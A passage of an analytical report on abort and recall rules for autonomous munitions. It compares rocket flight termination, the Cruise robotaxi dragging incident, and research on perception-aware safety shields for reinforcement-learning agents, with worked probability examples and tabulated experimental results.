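Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has an interest in how others see Russian weapons. The lack of antennas alone would not prove autonomy, because some drones in this war receive their pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable. The terrain images and the targeting code are therefore stronger evidence, if the Ukrainian descriptions of them are accurate.

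Experts also describe the drone in different but compatible ways. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, and the software was to choose the particular object.

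As far as anyone has established, the drone killed the victims because it failed to clear a building, so their deaths are not evidence that the software mistook people for propane tanks. Local air defence officials said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones against civilian objects such as fuel pumps, though they did not know why. People had deliberately chosen the petrol station as a target, so a perfect classifier would not have prevented the attack.

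This drone had no antenna, so it could not have received a recall. A command rule would have been useless, and a permission rule that depended on radio would have kept the drone from attacking at all. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly argues that once a drone is jammed, only the instructions people gave it before launch matter for legal responsibility. The Zaporizhzhia drone was in that position from take-off, even without jamming.

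Its makers could still have built in limits that needed no radio. The drone had terrain images, so it could have aborted without satellite navigation when the view did not match them, as Storm Shadow appears to do. A limit on where the drone could attack would have made no difference if the petrol station lay inside the permitted area. A rule to abort whenever the camera detected a person nearby would have addressed the danger more directly, but the drone would rarely have completed its mission, because a petrol station in a city is seldom empty.

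The limit most relevant to this crash is one that lets the warhead explode only after the drone's camera has found the target. Under that limit, the warhead might not have exploded when the drone hit a wall, unless the software had already picked out a tank. The published evidence does not establish whether it had. The limit would also have had a military drawback, because an enemy can recover the computer from a drone that fails to explode. Ukrainian investigators did so with some of the Russian drones.

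Some experts told Kramer that armed forces should have to put AI in their weapons because a drone with a camera, unlike an artillery shell, can make decisions before it strikes. That is an advantage only if the designers also give the drone conditions for stopping and somewhere safe to go when it stops. Winnefeld could hope that an unarmed helicopter would run out of fuel over farmland. But a drone that aborts over a city with a live warhead and no radio must either fly to a crash point that its planners chose before launch or come down among people.

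## Abort rules in rockets and driverless cars

A rocket that goes off course, like a drone that aborts over a city, has to come down somewhere. Safety officers at Cape Canaveral have been ready to destroy errant rockets since launches began there in 1950, and they keep ships and aircraft out of the area below. A driverless taxi has a similar problem after a collision, when it must either stay where it is or move out of the traffic. Enough is public about rocket and driverless car failures to separate mistakes in recognising the trigger from mistakes in the abort itself.

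### How a launch range ends a flight

A large rocket carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant, so US launch sites, known as ranges, require a flight termination system that can destroy the rocket in the air or cut off its engines. The system usually destroys the rocket by firing explosive charges that tear open its tanks. Cutting off the engines is enough if the rocket will then fall into empty ocean.

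In the older arrangement, a safety officer on the ground decides whether to end the flight. Before launch, analysts mark on a map the area where the rocket may safely fall. During the flight, a computer continuously calculates where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point is about to leave the area, the officer sends a coded radio command to end the flight. In August 1998, an exposed wire in a Titan IV rocket caused a short circuit about 40 seconds after launch, and the rocket went out of control. Officers destroyed it 5 seconds later.

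Newer rockets carry a computer that checks the same kind of limits and gives the command itself. O'Callaghan, a journalist writing for the magazine Aerospace America, quotes a NASA manager as saying that a person typically needs three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard system needs milliseconds. The onboard computer can also keep working when the rocket is over the horizon and out of contact with the ground. In 2017, a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to leave Cape Canaveral with nobody ready to press the button.

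US range standards require engineers to be 95 percent confident that the system will work at least 999 times in 1,000. To demonstrate that directly, they would have to run 2,995 tests without a failure. They can't destroy that many rockets, so they test the components instead and install two complete sets. As with voting detectors, the second set helps little against a shared cause of failure. The standard covers the risk that the system fails when someone needs it, but does not limit how often an officer may use it by mistake.

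An officer who loses the tracking data can no longer tell where the rocket would land. The rocket may be on course or turning towards a town. Ranges therefore use a permission rule, which lets the flight continue only while the officer has recent data.

Launch ranges also have a method for deciding how recent the data must be. Analysts work out how quickly a malfunctioning rocket could get from its planned course to a place where it endangers people. If its landing point could move towards a town 100 kilometres away at 5 kilometres a second, the officer has 20 seconds. If the decision takes 5 of those, the data can be missing for up to 15 seconds. Once the rocket can no longer reach anyone, the range can switch the termination system off.

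The same method could set the length of a munition's permission. A munition that flies at 30 metres a second and is 3 kilometres from the nearest school needs at least 100 seconds to reach it, so a permission could safely last almost that long, and less as the munition got closer. This works for protecting a known place, but not when headquarters recalls the munition because the soldiers at the target have surrendered, since the munition may be directly above them.

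### Electron: the wrong data about a sound rocket

On 25 May 2017 Rocket Lab, a US and New Zealand company, launched its first Electron, a small rocket for carrying satellites, from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes later, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. Safety officers followed their procedure and terminated the flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), Electron's termination system shuts down the engines. The rocket was already in space but did not reach orbit.

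Rocket Lab investigated for two months and examined more than 25,000 channels of flight data. It concluded that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officers. This corrupted the data and led to what the company called a "data loss time out". Peter Beck, its chief executive, told SpaceNews that fixing the problem amounted to ticking a box in some software.

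Rocket Lab had an interest in clearing its rocket, but SatNews (2017) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had overseen the investigation and would review the findings. Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment had also kept collecting data, which confirmed that Electron was on course when the officers ended the flight.

The officers applied their rule correctly if the trigger is lost data, but this was a false abort if the trigger is a rocket that endangers people. The second reading is more useful because the range wanted to protect people, and lost data was only evidence that they might be in danger. As on USS Gettysburg, better evidence was available on equipment that the decision-makers were not using.

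The range could have required both sets of equipment to lose contact before anyone ended the flight. That would have saved this Electron, but public safety would have depended partly on data from a company with an interest in reaching orbit. From December 2019, Rocket Lab flew Electron with a fully autonomous onboard termination system that relied on the rocket's own navigation, so a fault in a ground receiver could no longer cause an abort.

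### Starship: the right command and a slow break-up

SpaceX's Starship rocket first flew on 20 April 2023 from Boca Chica, Texas. Just over two minutes after lift-off, it began a planned turn to release its upper stage but kept turning. The onboard safety system detected that the rocket had left its expected path and issued a destruct command. SpaceX said all the detonators fired.

In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) referred to an "unexpected delay" between the charges firing and Starship breaking up, but did not give its length. O'Callaghan puts it at 40 seconds, during which the rocket tumbled in one piece. Starship broke up about four minutes after lift-off, so the charges fired at roughly three minutes and 20 seconds. A propulsion engineer who studied the video frame by frame noticed gas venting just after the three-minute mark, which fits that estimate.

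Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that it "took way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. He also thought that falling into lower, denser air had helped to destroy the rocket, which the termination system should have done alone. The FAA accepted SpaceX's investigation report in September, with 63 corrective actions that included more analysis and testing of the safety system. When O'Callaghan wrote about the case that autumn, neither organisation had published a full technical account of what had gone wrong.

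The Electron abort worked even though the officers had bad evidence. Starship's abort came 40 seconds late, although the evidence was good and the system had already made the right decision. The failure came at the last step, when the vehicle has to carry out the order while stopping is still possible, so a better sensor or a more cautious abort threshold would not have helped.

The delay injured nobody, because the debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, told O'Callaghan that the rocket could have killed people if it had headed in another direction. At a lower altitude, it could have reached the ground intact in less than 40 seconds.

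### Rockets that officials chose not to destroy

Aborting a rocket flight over empty sea harms almost nobody, even if the abort is a mistake, but near a town the falling wreckage may be more dangerous than the rocket.

In January 2018 an Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over or very close to the town of Kourou. It was heading for an orbit tilted 20.6 degrees to the equator instead of 3. Officials reportedly let the rocket continue because it was otherwise flying well and they thought debris from destroying it would be a greater danger to the town than letting it fly on. It reached space, and its two satellites survived in a lower orbit than planned.

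A similar decision went badly in China on 15 February 1996, when a Long March 3B tipped over immediately after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system but that officials did not use it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Eleazer is the only source given for that motive, so it is less certain than the crash. If he is right, the officials were wrong to put protecting those buildings ahead of the risk to people nearby.

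For the Space Shuttle, American safety officers had a display that continuously outlined the area where most of the debris would fall if they destroyed the vehicle at that moment. This let them judge the danger of aborting as well as the danger of continuing.

Rocket flight paths over the sea are not always clear of other traffic. ProPublica reports that Starship's test flights crossed busy Caribbean airspace and that three of the five launches in 2025 ended in explosions at unexpected points. The FAA had predicted that the effect on air traffic would be "minor or minimal".

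### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

When a driverless car has a problem it cannot handle, its software tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading. The standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other actions may be safer.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether a taxi should pull over or stay where it was after a collision. It based this decision on the type of road user involved, the apparent severity of the collision, and whether the impact was to the front or the side.

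At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street side by side. A woman crossing against the signal had stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the taxi's lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit her | Event |
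|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. The taxi is 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her. |
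| 5.8 | Sensors detect that one rear wheel is turning out of step, and the software orders a stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Analysts disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it could have done so by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, but thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because the taxi kept accelerating while she crossed its lane and its software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her.

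The dragging is easier to judge. The software located the impact from the last position at which it had tracked an object. The woman was lying so low that the taxi's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it ordered the taxi to move to the outermost lane.

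The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a proper place to stop. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed still despite its other mistake.

Cruise's designers had planned for the software to lose track of what the car had hit: after a collision, it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a person. But they set no similarly cautious default for the location of the impact. The software classified the collision as a side impact even though the position was uncertain, and applied the rest of the rule on that basis.

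Pulling over is sensible if the person is beside the car, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another collision, but it is about the worst thing the car can do if the person is underneath. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1 percent. The car had hit something that its software was already treating as a person, so the chance must have been far higher. A car that weighed the harms using reasonable probabilities would have stayed put, and so would one with a hard rule never to move after hitting a possible pedestrian.

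The software had not detected the woman under the taxi, but a cruder rule finally stopped the car because one wheel was not turning in step with the others. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the collision.

Koopman thinks the taxi should have waited for its remote assistance staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. San Francisco had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews, though a few more seconds in the lane would have added little to that problem. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

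Cruise commissioned the Exponent report, supplied the data for it and released it with many passages blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible. Its conclusion about the dragging is more credible because it damages Cruise. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October and accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging at their first meeting.

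Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that it said would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. As with the Fire Scout's flight hours, the error rate per decision could be much higher than the rate per mile, because the software makes this choice only after a collision.

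### What happens to a weapon that aborts

Destroying an uncrewed rocket over a cleared range is safe almost regardless of what has gone wrong. If the safety officer is wrong, the company loses a rocket. Pulling a driverless car over, however, is safe only if the software has correctly recognised what happened. Aborting a weapon can resemble either case, depending on where the weapon is and how much time it has left.

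On 27 July 2011 an unarmed Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile, took off on a test flight from Vandenberg on the Californian coast and headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Two sources of guidance data disagreed about its direction. Officers destroyed it although they could not confirm whether anyone was below, according to Burton Catledge, who commanded the operations group there. Nobody was hurt. Aborting an armed weapon's flight over a city would put more people at risk and would also require disposing of an explosive warhead.

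Diversion sends the weapon to an emptier place, as Storm Shadow reportedly does with its crash point. It works best early. A missile that can accelerate sideways at 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity, and turns t seconds before impact will move its point of impact by roughly ½ × 50 × t² metres. That is 400 metres with four seconds left, almost the distance between the hospital and the intended target in Kunduz, but only 25 metres with one second left. Such a late diversion may only move the explosion across the street, endangering people who were safe before the abort.

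Self-destruction is closer to what happens to a rocket, but it usually detonates the warhead. That may harm nobody if it happens high above open country, but over a crowded street, fragments will fall on people who might have been outside the blast if the weapon had struck its target.

A third possibility is to disarm the warhead and let the weapon fall. This avoids an immediate explosion but leaves explosives where the weapon lands, perhaps in somebody's house. A child may pick up the warhead months later, or a bomb disposal team may have to risk their lives to remove it. The weapon's records would then show a successful abort even though the warhead could still explode.

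None of these matches the Cruise taxi's safest option, which was to do nothing. A car can stand still while a person checks the camera image, but a munition in flight keeps using fuel. One in a dive has only seconds, so a munition needs an abort action it can choose without human help.

This changes the results for the recall order on the jammed link, because every abort in that example scored zero. If A is the expected loss from the abort itself, the weighing agent aborts when the probability of a recall exceeds (R + A)/L, a higher threshold than before. The table uses the same 1,000 missions, with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 100. Its first column gives the chance that an abort does as much harm as a strike after a recall, so A is 3 when that chance is 3 percent.

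| Chance that an abort does as much harm | Score, permission rule | Score, command rule | Harmful outcomes, permission rule | Harmful outcomes, command rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1,205 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 percent | −3,000 | −1,327 | 30 | 61 |
| 10 percent | −10,000 | −1,614 | 100 | 64 |

The permission rule aborts every mission on the jammed link, so its results worsen most when aborting is dangerous. When the risk from aborting is 3 percent, it causes only about half as much harm as the command rule but scores worse, because the score also counts the value of completed attacks. A weighing agent would therefore switch to continuing through silence. When the risk exceeds 6.3 percent, the probability of a recall given silence, the permission rule also causes more harm than the command rule. The case for stopping when in doubt therefore depends on having a safe way to stop.

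Rocket ranges secure an empty crash area in advance by choosing the route and keeping people away from the ground beneath it. An army cannot clear a city it is attacking, but planners can identify the last point on the approach from which the weapon could still reach an empty crash site. A hard rule could require a current permission at that point, much as the nuclear bombers needed an order to fly beyond a set point. Software could update the point in flight, as the Shuttle display updated its outline of falling debris. The rule would depend on a position and a map instead of a judgement about the camera image. If the target is in the middle of a large city, though, the last empty site may be a minute's flight away, and any way of obeying a recall sent during that minute would be dangerous.

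## Safety filters for learned agents that misperceive

A weapon needs only its position and a map to follow a rule tied to the last empty crash site, but to spare an unlisted hospital it has to recognise the building with a camera. The recognition software is usually trained on labelled pictures. The software that chooses the weapon's next action may also be trained, for example by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a simulator and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its score. Designers can add a shield, which checks every action the agent proposes and blocks those that could break a safety rule. Unlike a penalty in the score, a shield is a hard constraint, because it blocks an unsafe action however much reward the action would earn.

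In the simplest kind of shield, engineers list in advance which actions are safe in each possible state of the world, and the shield checks each action against the list for the current state. Even if the list is perfect, the shield can approve an unsafe action when the camera software reports the wrong state. It would not stop Trumbull's imaginary aircraft from diving on a school bus that the software had misidentified as an armoured vehicle.

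Several research groups have designed safety filters, known as shields, that account for an agent's perception errors. Their experiments use simulated aircraft on taxiways, small grid puzzles and a pole balanced on a cart, and none involves a weapon.

### Updating a belief from an unreliable report

Engineers usually describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This model specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The agent never sees the state, only observations, and the model gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent can use its observations to update its belief about the state.

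Suppose a munition is approaching a building and can either attack or abort. Before it looks, the chance that the building is a hospital is 20 percent. Its camera software reports either "hospital" or "clear". The software wrongly reports "clear" for 20 percent of hospitals and correctly reports "clear" for 90 percent of other buildings. These figures are invented.

Of 1,000 such approaches, 200 have a hospital present, and the software reports "clear" in 40 of those 200. It also reports "clear" in 720 of the other 800. After one "clear" report, the chance of a hospital is therefore 40/760, or 5.3 percent. If the software reports "hospital" instead, the chance rises to 160/240, or 67 percent.

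A second "clear" report reduces the chance of a hospital to 8/656, or 1.2 percent, if the software's errors in the two pictures are independent.

An agent that weighs the mission's value would compare the 5.3 percent with its threshold, but a shield needs a test that doesn't depend on that value. Researchers have proposed several such tests.

### Three designs

The strictest design permits an action only if it is safe in every state the agent could be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield of this kind for agents that learn in a POMDP. After each action and observation, the shield rules out states that are no longer possible. It then blocks any action that could leave the agent unable to guarantee that it will avoid disaster and eventually reach its goal.

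This shield depends only on what can happen, not on how likely it is. That makes it robust to errors in probability estimates, but it treats a remote possibility the same as a strong one. The munition's software sometimes reports "clear" when a hospital is present, so no number of "clear" reports rules out a hospital, and the shield never permits an attack.

The second design uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to make the camera software report a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers run the software on labelled pictures not used in training and record how strongly it favoured the correct answer in each. They then choose a cut-off that the correct answer passes in, say, 95 percent of the pictures. In operation, the software reports every state that passes the cut-off, so the set should contain the true state at least 95 percent of the time. *Conformal Safety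 Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield that permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

This shield permits the attack if the munition's software outputs a set containing only "hospital absent", and blocks it if the set contains both states. But the 95 percent is an average over all pictures. If a fifth of the pictures show hospitals, and the 5 percent of sets that leave out the true state all belong to hospital pictures, the shield will miss a quarter of the hospitals and still meet its guarantee.

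The third design keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. Engineers have to estimate the software's error rates from a limited number of pictures, so Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each rate with an interval. Many beliefs are then consistent with the same observations, one for each combination of rates within the intervals. The shield permits an action a only if

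min Σ b(s) · ok(s, a) ≥ β

Here b(s) is the probability of state s under belief b, and ok(s, a) is 1 if a shield with perfect perception would permit action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The sum over all states is the probability under b that the action is permissible. The minimum is over all consistent beliefs, and the designers choose the threshold β.

Suppose engineers tested the munition's software on 30 pictures of hospitals and 100 pictures of other buildings, and it labeled 6 of the hospitals and 90 of the other buildings "clear". The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard method that Scarbro and Mangal use, puts the rate of "clear" labels between 8 and 39 percent for hospitals and between 82 and 95 percent for other buildings. Each interval has a 95 percent confidence level, so the chance that at least one misses the true rate is at most 10 percent.

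The worst combination is that the software misses 39 percent of hospitals and clears only 82 percent of other buildings. After one "clear" report, the chance of a hospital is then

0.2 × 0.39 / (0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 10.6 percent

The probability that the attack is permissible is therefore at least 89.4 percent. The shield blocks the attack if β is 90 percent, which is equivalent to an abort threshold of 10 percent applied to the worst consistent belief. A simpler shield that uses only the best estimates of the error rates would permit the attack, because it calculates a probability of 94.7 percent.

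| Shield, with β at 90 percent where it applies | After one "clear" report | After two "clear" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in every possible state | Block | Block |
| One belief from the best estimates | Permit (94.7 percent) | Permit (98.8 percent) |
| Intervals on the error rates | Block (89.4 percent at worst) | Permit (94.6 percent at worst) |

More test data would also change the result. With ten times as many pictures in the same proportions, the intervals would shrink and the worst case after one "clear" report would be about 93 percent, so the shield would permit the attack immediately.

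With more than two states, the exact set of consistent beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to track, because each new observation multiplies the combinations that could be the worst case. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a larger, simpler set defined only by the highest and lowest probability of each state. They find these limits by linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a quantity under linear constraints. Because the larger set includes every belief in the exact one, the approximation blocks every action that the exact calculation would block, though it can also block others unnecessarily.

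They also prove a guarantee for a whole mission. Let γ be the lowest probability that a permissible action taken in a safe state leads to another safe state. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the probability that an agent stays safe at every one of H steps is at least (βγ)^H. In their simulations γ is 1, so with β at 95 percent the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The guarantee is more useful for a munition that makes one irreversible decision, because H is then 1.

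### Shielded and unshielded agents

Carr and colleagues compared agents with and without their shield on six grid puzzles. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In Avoid, it must reach the opposite corner without meeting patrolling robots whose speed it does not know. The researchers tried five learning methods and reported the number of safety violations for one, a standard algorithm called REINFORCE. The figures are averages over the six puzzles, and an agent can commit at most one violation per attempt, or episode.

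| How the agent learned | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| With a shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the safety rule in 63 percent of its 5,000 training episodes and kept breaking it afterwards. The shielded agent never broke the rule, as the theory predicts when the shield's model includes everything that can happen. The model in this experiment did.

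An agent that only maximises its score can take too much risk or too little under uncertainty. At one point in Obstacle, an unshielded agent using another learning method could have been in any of several squares, and moving south led towards a trap from some of them. It estimated that moving south was worth 784 points and moving west 733, so it went south twice, hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. This is equivalent to missing an abort. In Avoid, the penalty led the unshielded agent to stay in a corner that the robots could not reach, which is equivalent to aborting every mission. It scored about −100, when the best possible score was 991.

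Better information alone did not replace the shield. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent received the list of states it could be in and the list of actions the shield would have permitted, but a shielded agent that received only the raw observations still did much better. The unshielded agent could ignore the list of permitted actions, and following it did not always improve the agent's score.

The shield also had drawbacks. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. When the researchers allowed only very short episodes, an unshielded rover often reached its goal by risking an empty tank, while the shielded rover turned back to recharge and ran out of time. In Evade, where the goal is hard to find, a shielded agent that chose at random among the permitted actions reached it only 8 percent of the time.

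### Five shields on four tasks

The 2022 experiments gave the shield a model that left out no real possibility, and most of the puzzles were small. Scarbro and Mangal tested shields with error rates that engineers would have to estimate. They used four simulated tasks:

- **TaxiNet.** An aircraft must stay near the centre line of a runway. The camera software's error rates come from data on real autonomous taxiing. The model has 16 states and 16 possible observations.
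- **Obstacle.** An agent crosses a grid with obstacles. There are 50 states but only 3 possible observations, so very different positions look the same.
- **CartPole.** An agent balances a pole on a moving cart. There are 82 states and 82 observations, and one observation nearly identifies the state.
- **Refuel.** An agent crosses a grid with limited fuel, and its observations do not reveal directly whether a crash is near or the tank is empty. There are 344 states and 29 observations.

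The same kind of trained agent proposed actions in every task. If a shield blocked its choice, the software substituted a random permitted action. Each run ended with the agent failing by entering an unsafe state, getting stuck because the shield permitted no action, or completing the run safely.

Besides the interval shield and the 2022 shield, the researchers tested three others. One uses only the latest observation, and another updates a single belief from the best estimates. The third is a version of the interval shield that needs less computation. It tracks at most 500 sample beliefs, which may not include the worst one. For each shield, the table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and succeeded, in that order, at the value of β that produced the fewest failures.

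| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Safe in every possible state | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |
| One belief from best estimates | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sample beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
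| Intervals | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |

The choice of shield made almost no difference on CartPole, much as the choice between a command rule and a weighing agent made little difference on a clean radio link. On the harder tasks, the shields with the fewest failures let the agent do very little. With the shield that requires safety in every possible state, the agent completed no runs on TaxiNet or Obstacle. The agent failed less often with the interval shield than with the single-belief shield on both tasks, and it also completed slightly more runs on TaxiNet.

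The interval shield's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than it looks in the table. With 200 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly lie between 20 and 32 percent for the interval shield and between 29 and 43 percent for the single-belief shield, and these ranges overlap. The researchers also chose each β after seeing the results, which favours settings that did well by chance. In further TaxiNet runs with intervals of different widths, the best interval shield failed slightly less often than the best single-belief shield (27 percent of runs against 29.5 percent) but got stuck far more often (19.5 percent against 0.5 percent).

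When the researchers chose β to maximize completed runs, the ranking changed. The single-belief shield completed 63 percent of runs on TaxiNet and failed in 36 percent. On Refuel, the crude shield that considers only the latest observation did best, completing 97 percent of runs and failing in 3 percent.

The best shield depends on how bad a failure is compared with getting stuck. On TaxiNet, the interval shield beats the single-belief shield at its most productive setting once a failure is about twice as bad as getting stuck. Once a failure is more than about four times as bad, the shield that permits almost nothing beats both. In the recall example with a reward of 10, a missed abort was nine times as bad as a false one. At that ratio, a designer choosing among these shields would pick the one that permits almost nothing, which got stuck in nine runs out of ten.

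Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal design on a different TaxiNet data set, made from simulated pictures. When its sets were meant to contain the true state 99.5 percent of the time, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. At 95 percent, it never got stuck but failed in 75 percent of runs. The interval shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. One reason for the difference may be that the conformal shield uses only the current picture, while a belief also draws on earlier ones.

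Scarbro and colleagues found the same trade-off in the original conformal experiment, which used a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft and 5,500 pictures from its camera. At 95 percent coverage, the shield seldom got stuck and completed more runs than a shield that treated the camera as always correct. At higher coverage, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

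### How much computing the shields need

The interval shield took an average of 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, while the single-belief shield took about a hundredth of a millisecond. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 21 metres in 83 milliseconds, which may be tolerable, but TaxiNet has only 16 states and the timing comes from a server processor. On Refuel, which has 344 states, the interval shield was too slow to use. Even the version that needs less computation took 384 milliseconds, in which the missile would cover 96 metres.

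The shield that tracks possible states makes its main calculations before the mission, but the number of sets of states it may have to consider roughly doubles with each additional state. Sixteen states can form 65,535 sets, and 50 states can form more than a quadrillion, although an agent can reach only some of them. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a large problem into smaller ones, such as the four quarters of a grid, and build a shield for each. They report that this works in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. A city seen through a camera is harder to divide this way, because an error in recognising a building can affect decisions everywhere.

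### When the error rates change

All three designs can fail if operating conditions differ from those in which engineers collected their data. The interval shield accounts for a small number of pictures, but its guarantee holds only if they were taken in the same conditions as the mission. If engineers photographed hospitals only in clear weather, more pictures of that kind would narrow the intervals around the wrong rate for missions in other weather.

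Suppose dust over the city makes the munition's software miss 70 percent of hospitals instead of 20. The interval shield still uses an upper limit of 39 percent for the miss rate. After two "clear" reports, it calculates that the chance of a hospital is no more than 5.4 percent and permits the attack, but the true chance is 13 percent. In 1,000 approaches, a munition that attacks after two "clear" reports would now hit 98 hospitals instead of 8. Each further "clear" report would lower the shield's calculated risk faster than the real risk.

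The interval shield is harmed less by a change in where the weapon goes than by a change in the camera's errors. It uses a separate error rate for each state, and the software's chance of missing a hospital need not be different in a district with more hospitals. A conformal guarantee is more fragile because it requires new pictures to resemble a random draw from the same collection as the test pictures. A shield changes the agent's actions and therefore the pictures the agent sees. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting new test pictures with the shield running, then repeating the process, but they leave proving that this would restore the guarantee to future work.

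But if hospitals are more common in the new district, the munition's starting belief of 20 percent is too low, and the interval shield does not by itself put an interval around that number.

Scarbro and Mangal also assume that engineers know the exact probability that each action will lead to each possible next state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate a range for each probability from samples. They report that shields built on single best estimates can violate their safety limits. Their own shield reads the state directly, so it does not solve the problem of a camera that reports the wrong state.

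An enemy can change the error rates on purpose. Scarbro and Mangal ran what they call an adversarial test, in which a program searched within the intervals for the error rates that made the agent fail most often. On TaxiNet, the interval shield then failed in 27 percent of runs and got stuck in 34.5 percent. But the program kept one set of rates for the whole run and never tried rates outside the intervals. The mathematics covers a stronger opponent, who can choose new rates at every step as long as the rates stay within the intervals.

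A real opponent has no reason to keep the software's error rates within the range seen in testing. Soldiers who learn that a munition spares hospitals can paint red crosses on their depots, which makes the software report "hospital" far more often than it did in testing. The munition will then abort, which harms only the mission. An enemy who wanted the munition to strike a hospital, perhaps to discredit the army that launched it, could cover the hospital's markings. The shield would then underestimate the risk of striking a hospital, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the error.

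### When the shield permits nothing

Scarbro and colleagues counted stuck runs separately from failures. This makes sense for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop, take another picture or call a human operator. They mention these options but do not address how to choose among them.

A munition in flight may have no such option. Suppose it can either attack or divert to a crash site. The worst-case chance that the action is safe is 89 percent for the attack and 85 percent for the diversion, because people may have moved to the crash site. With β at 90 percent, the shield blocks both, so the designers have to specify what the munition does when every action fails the test. They could make it choose the least dangerous action, but here that would be the attack, so a rule meant to prevent doubtful attacks would cause one. They could instead always permit the diversion and accept its risk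 without testing it.

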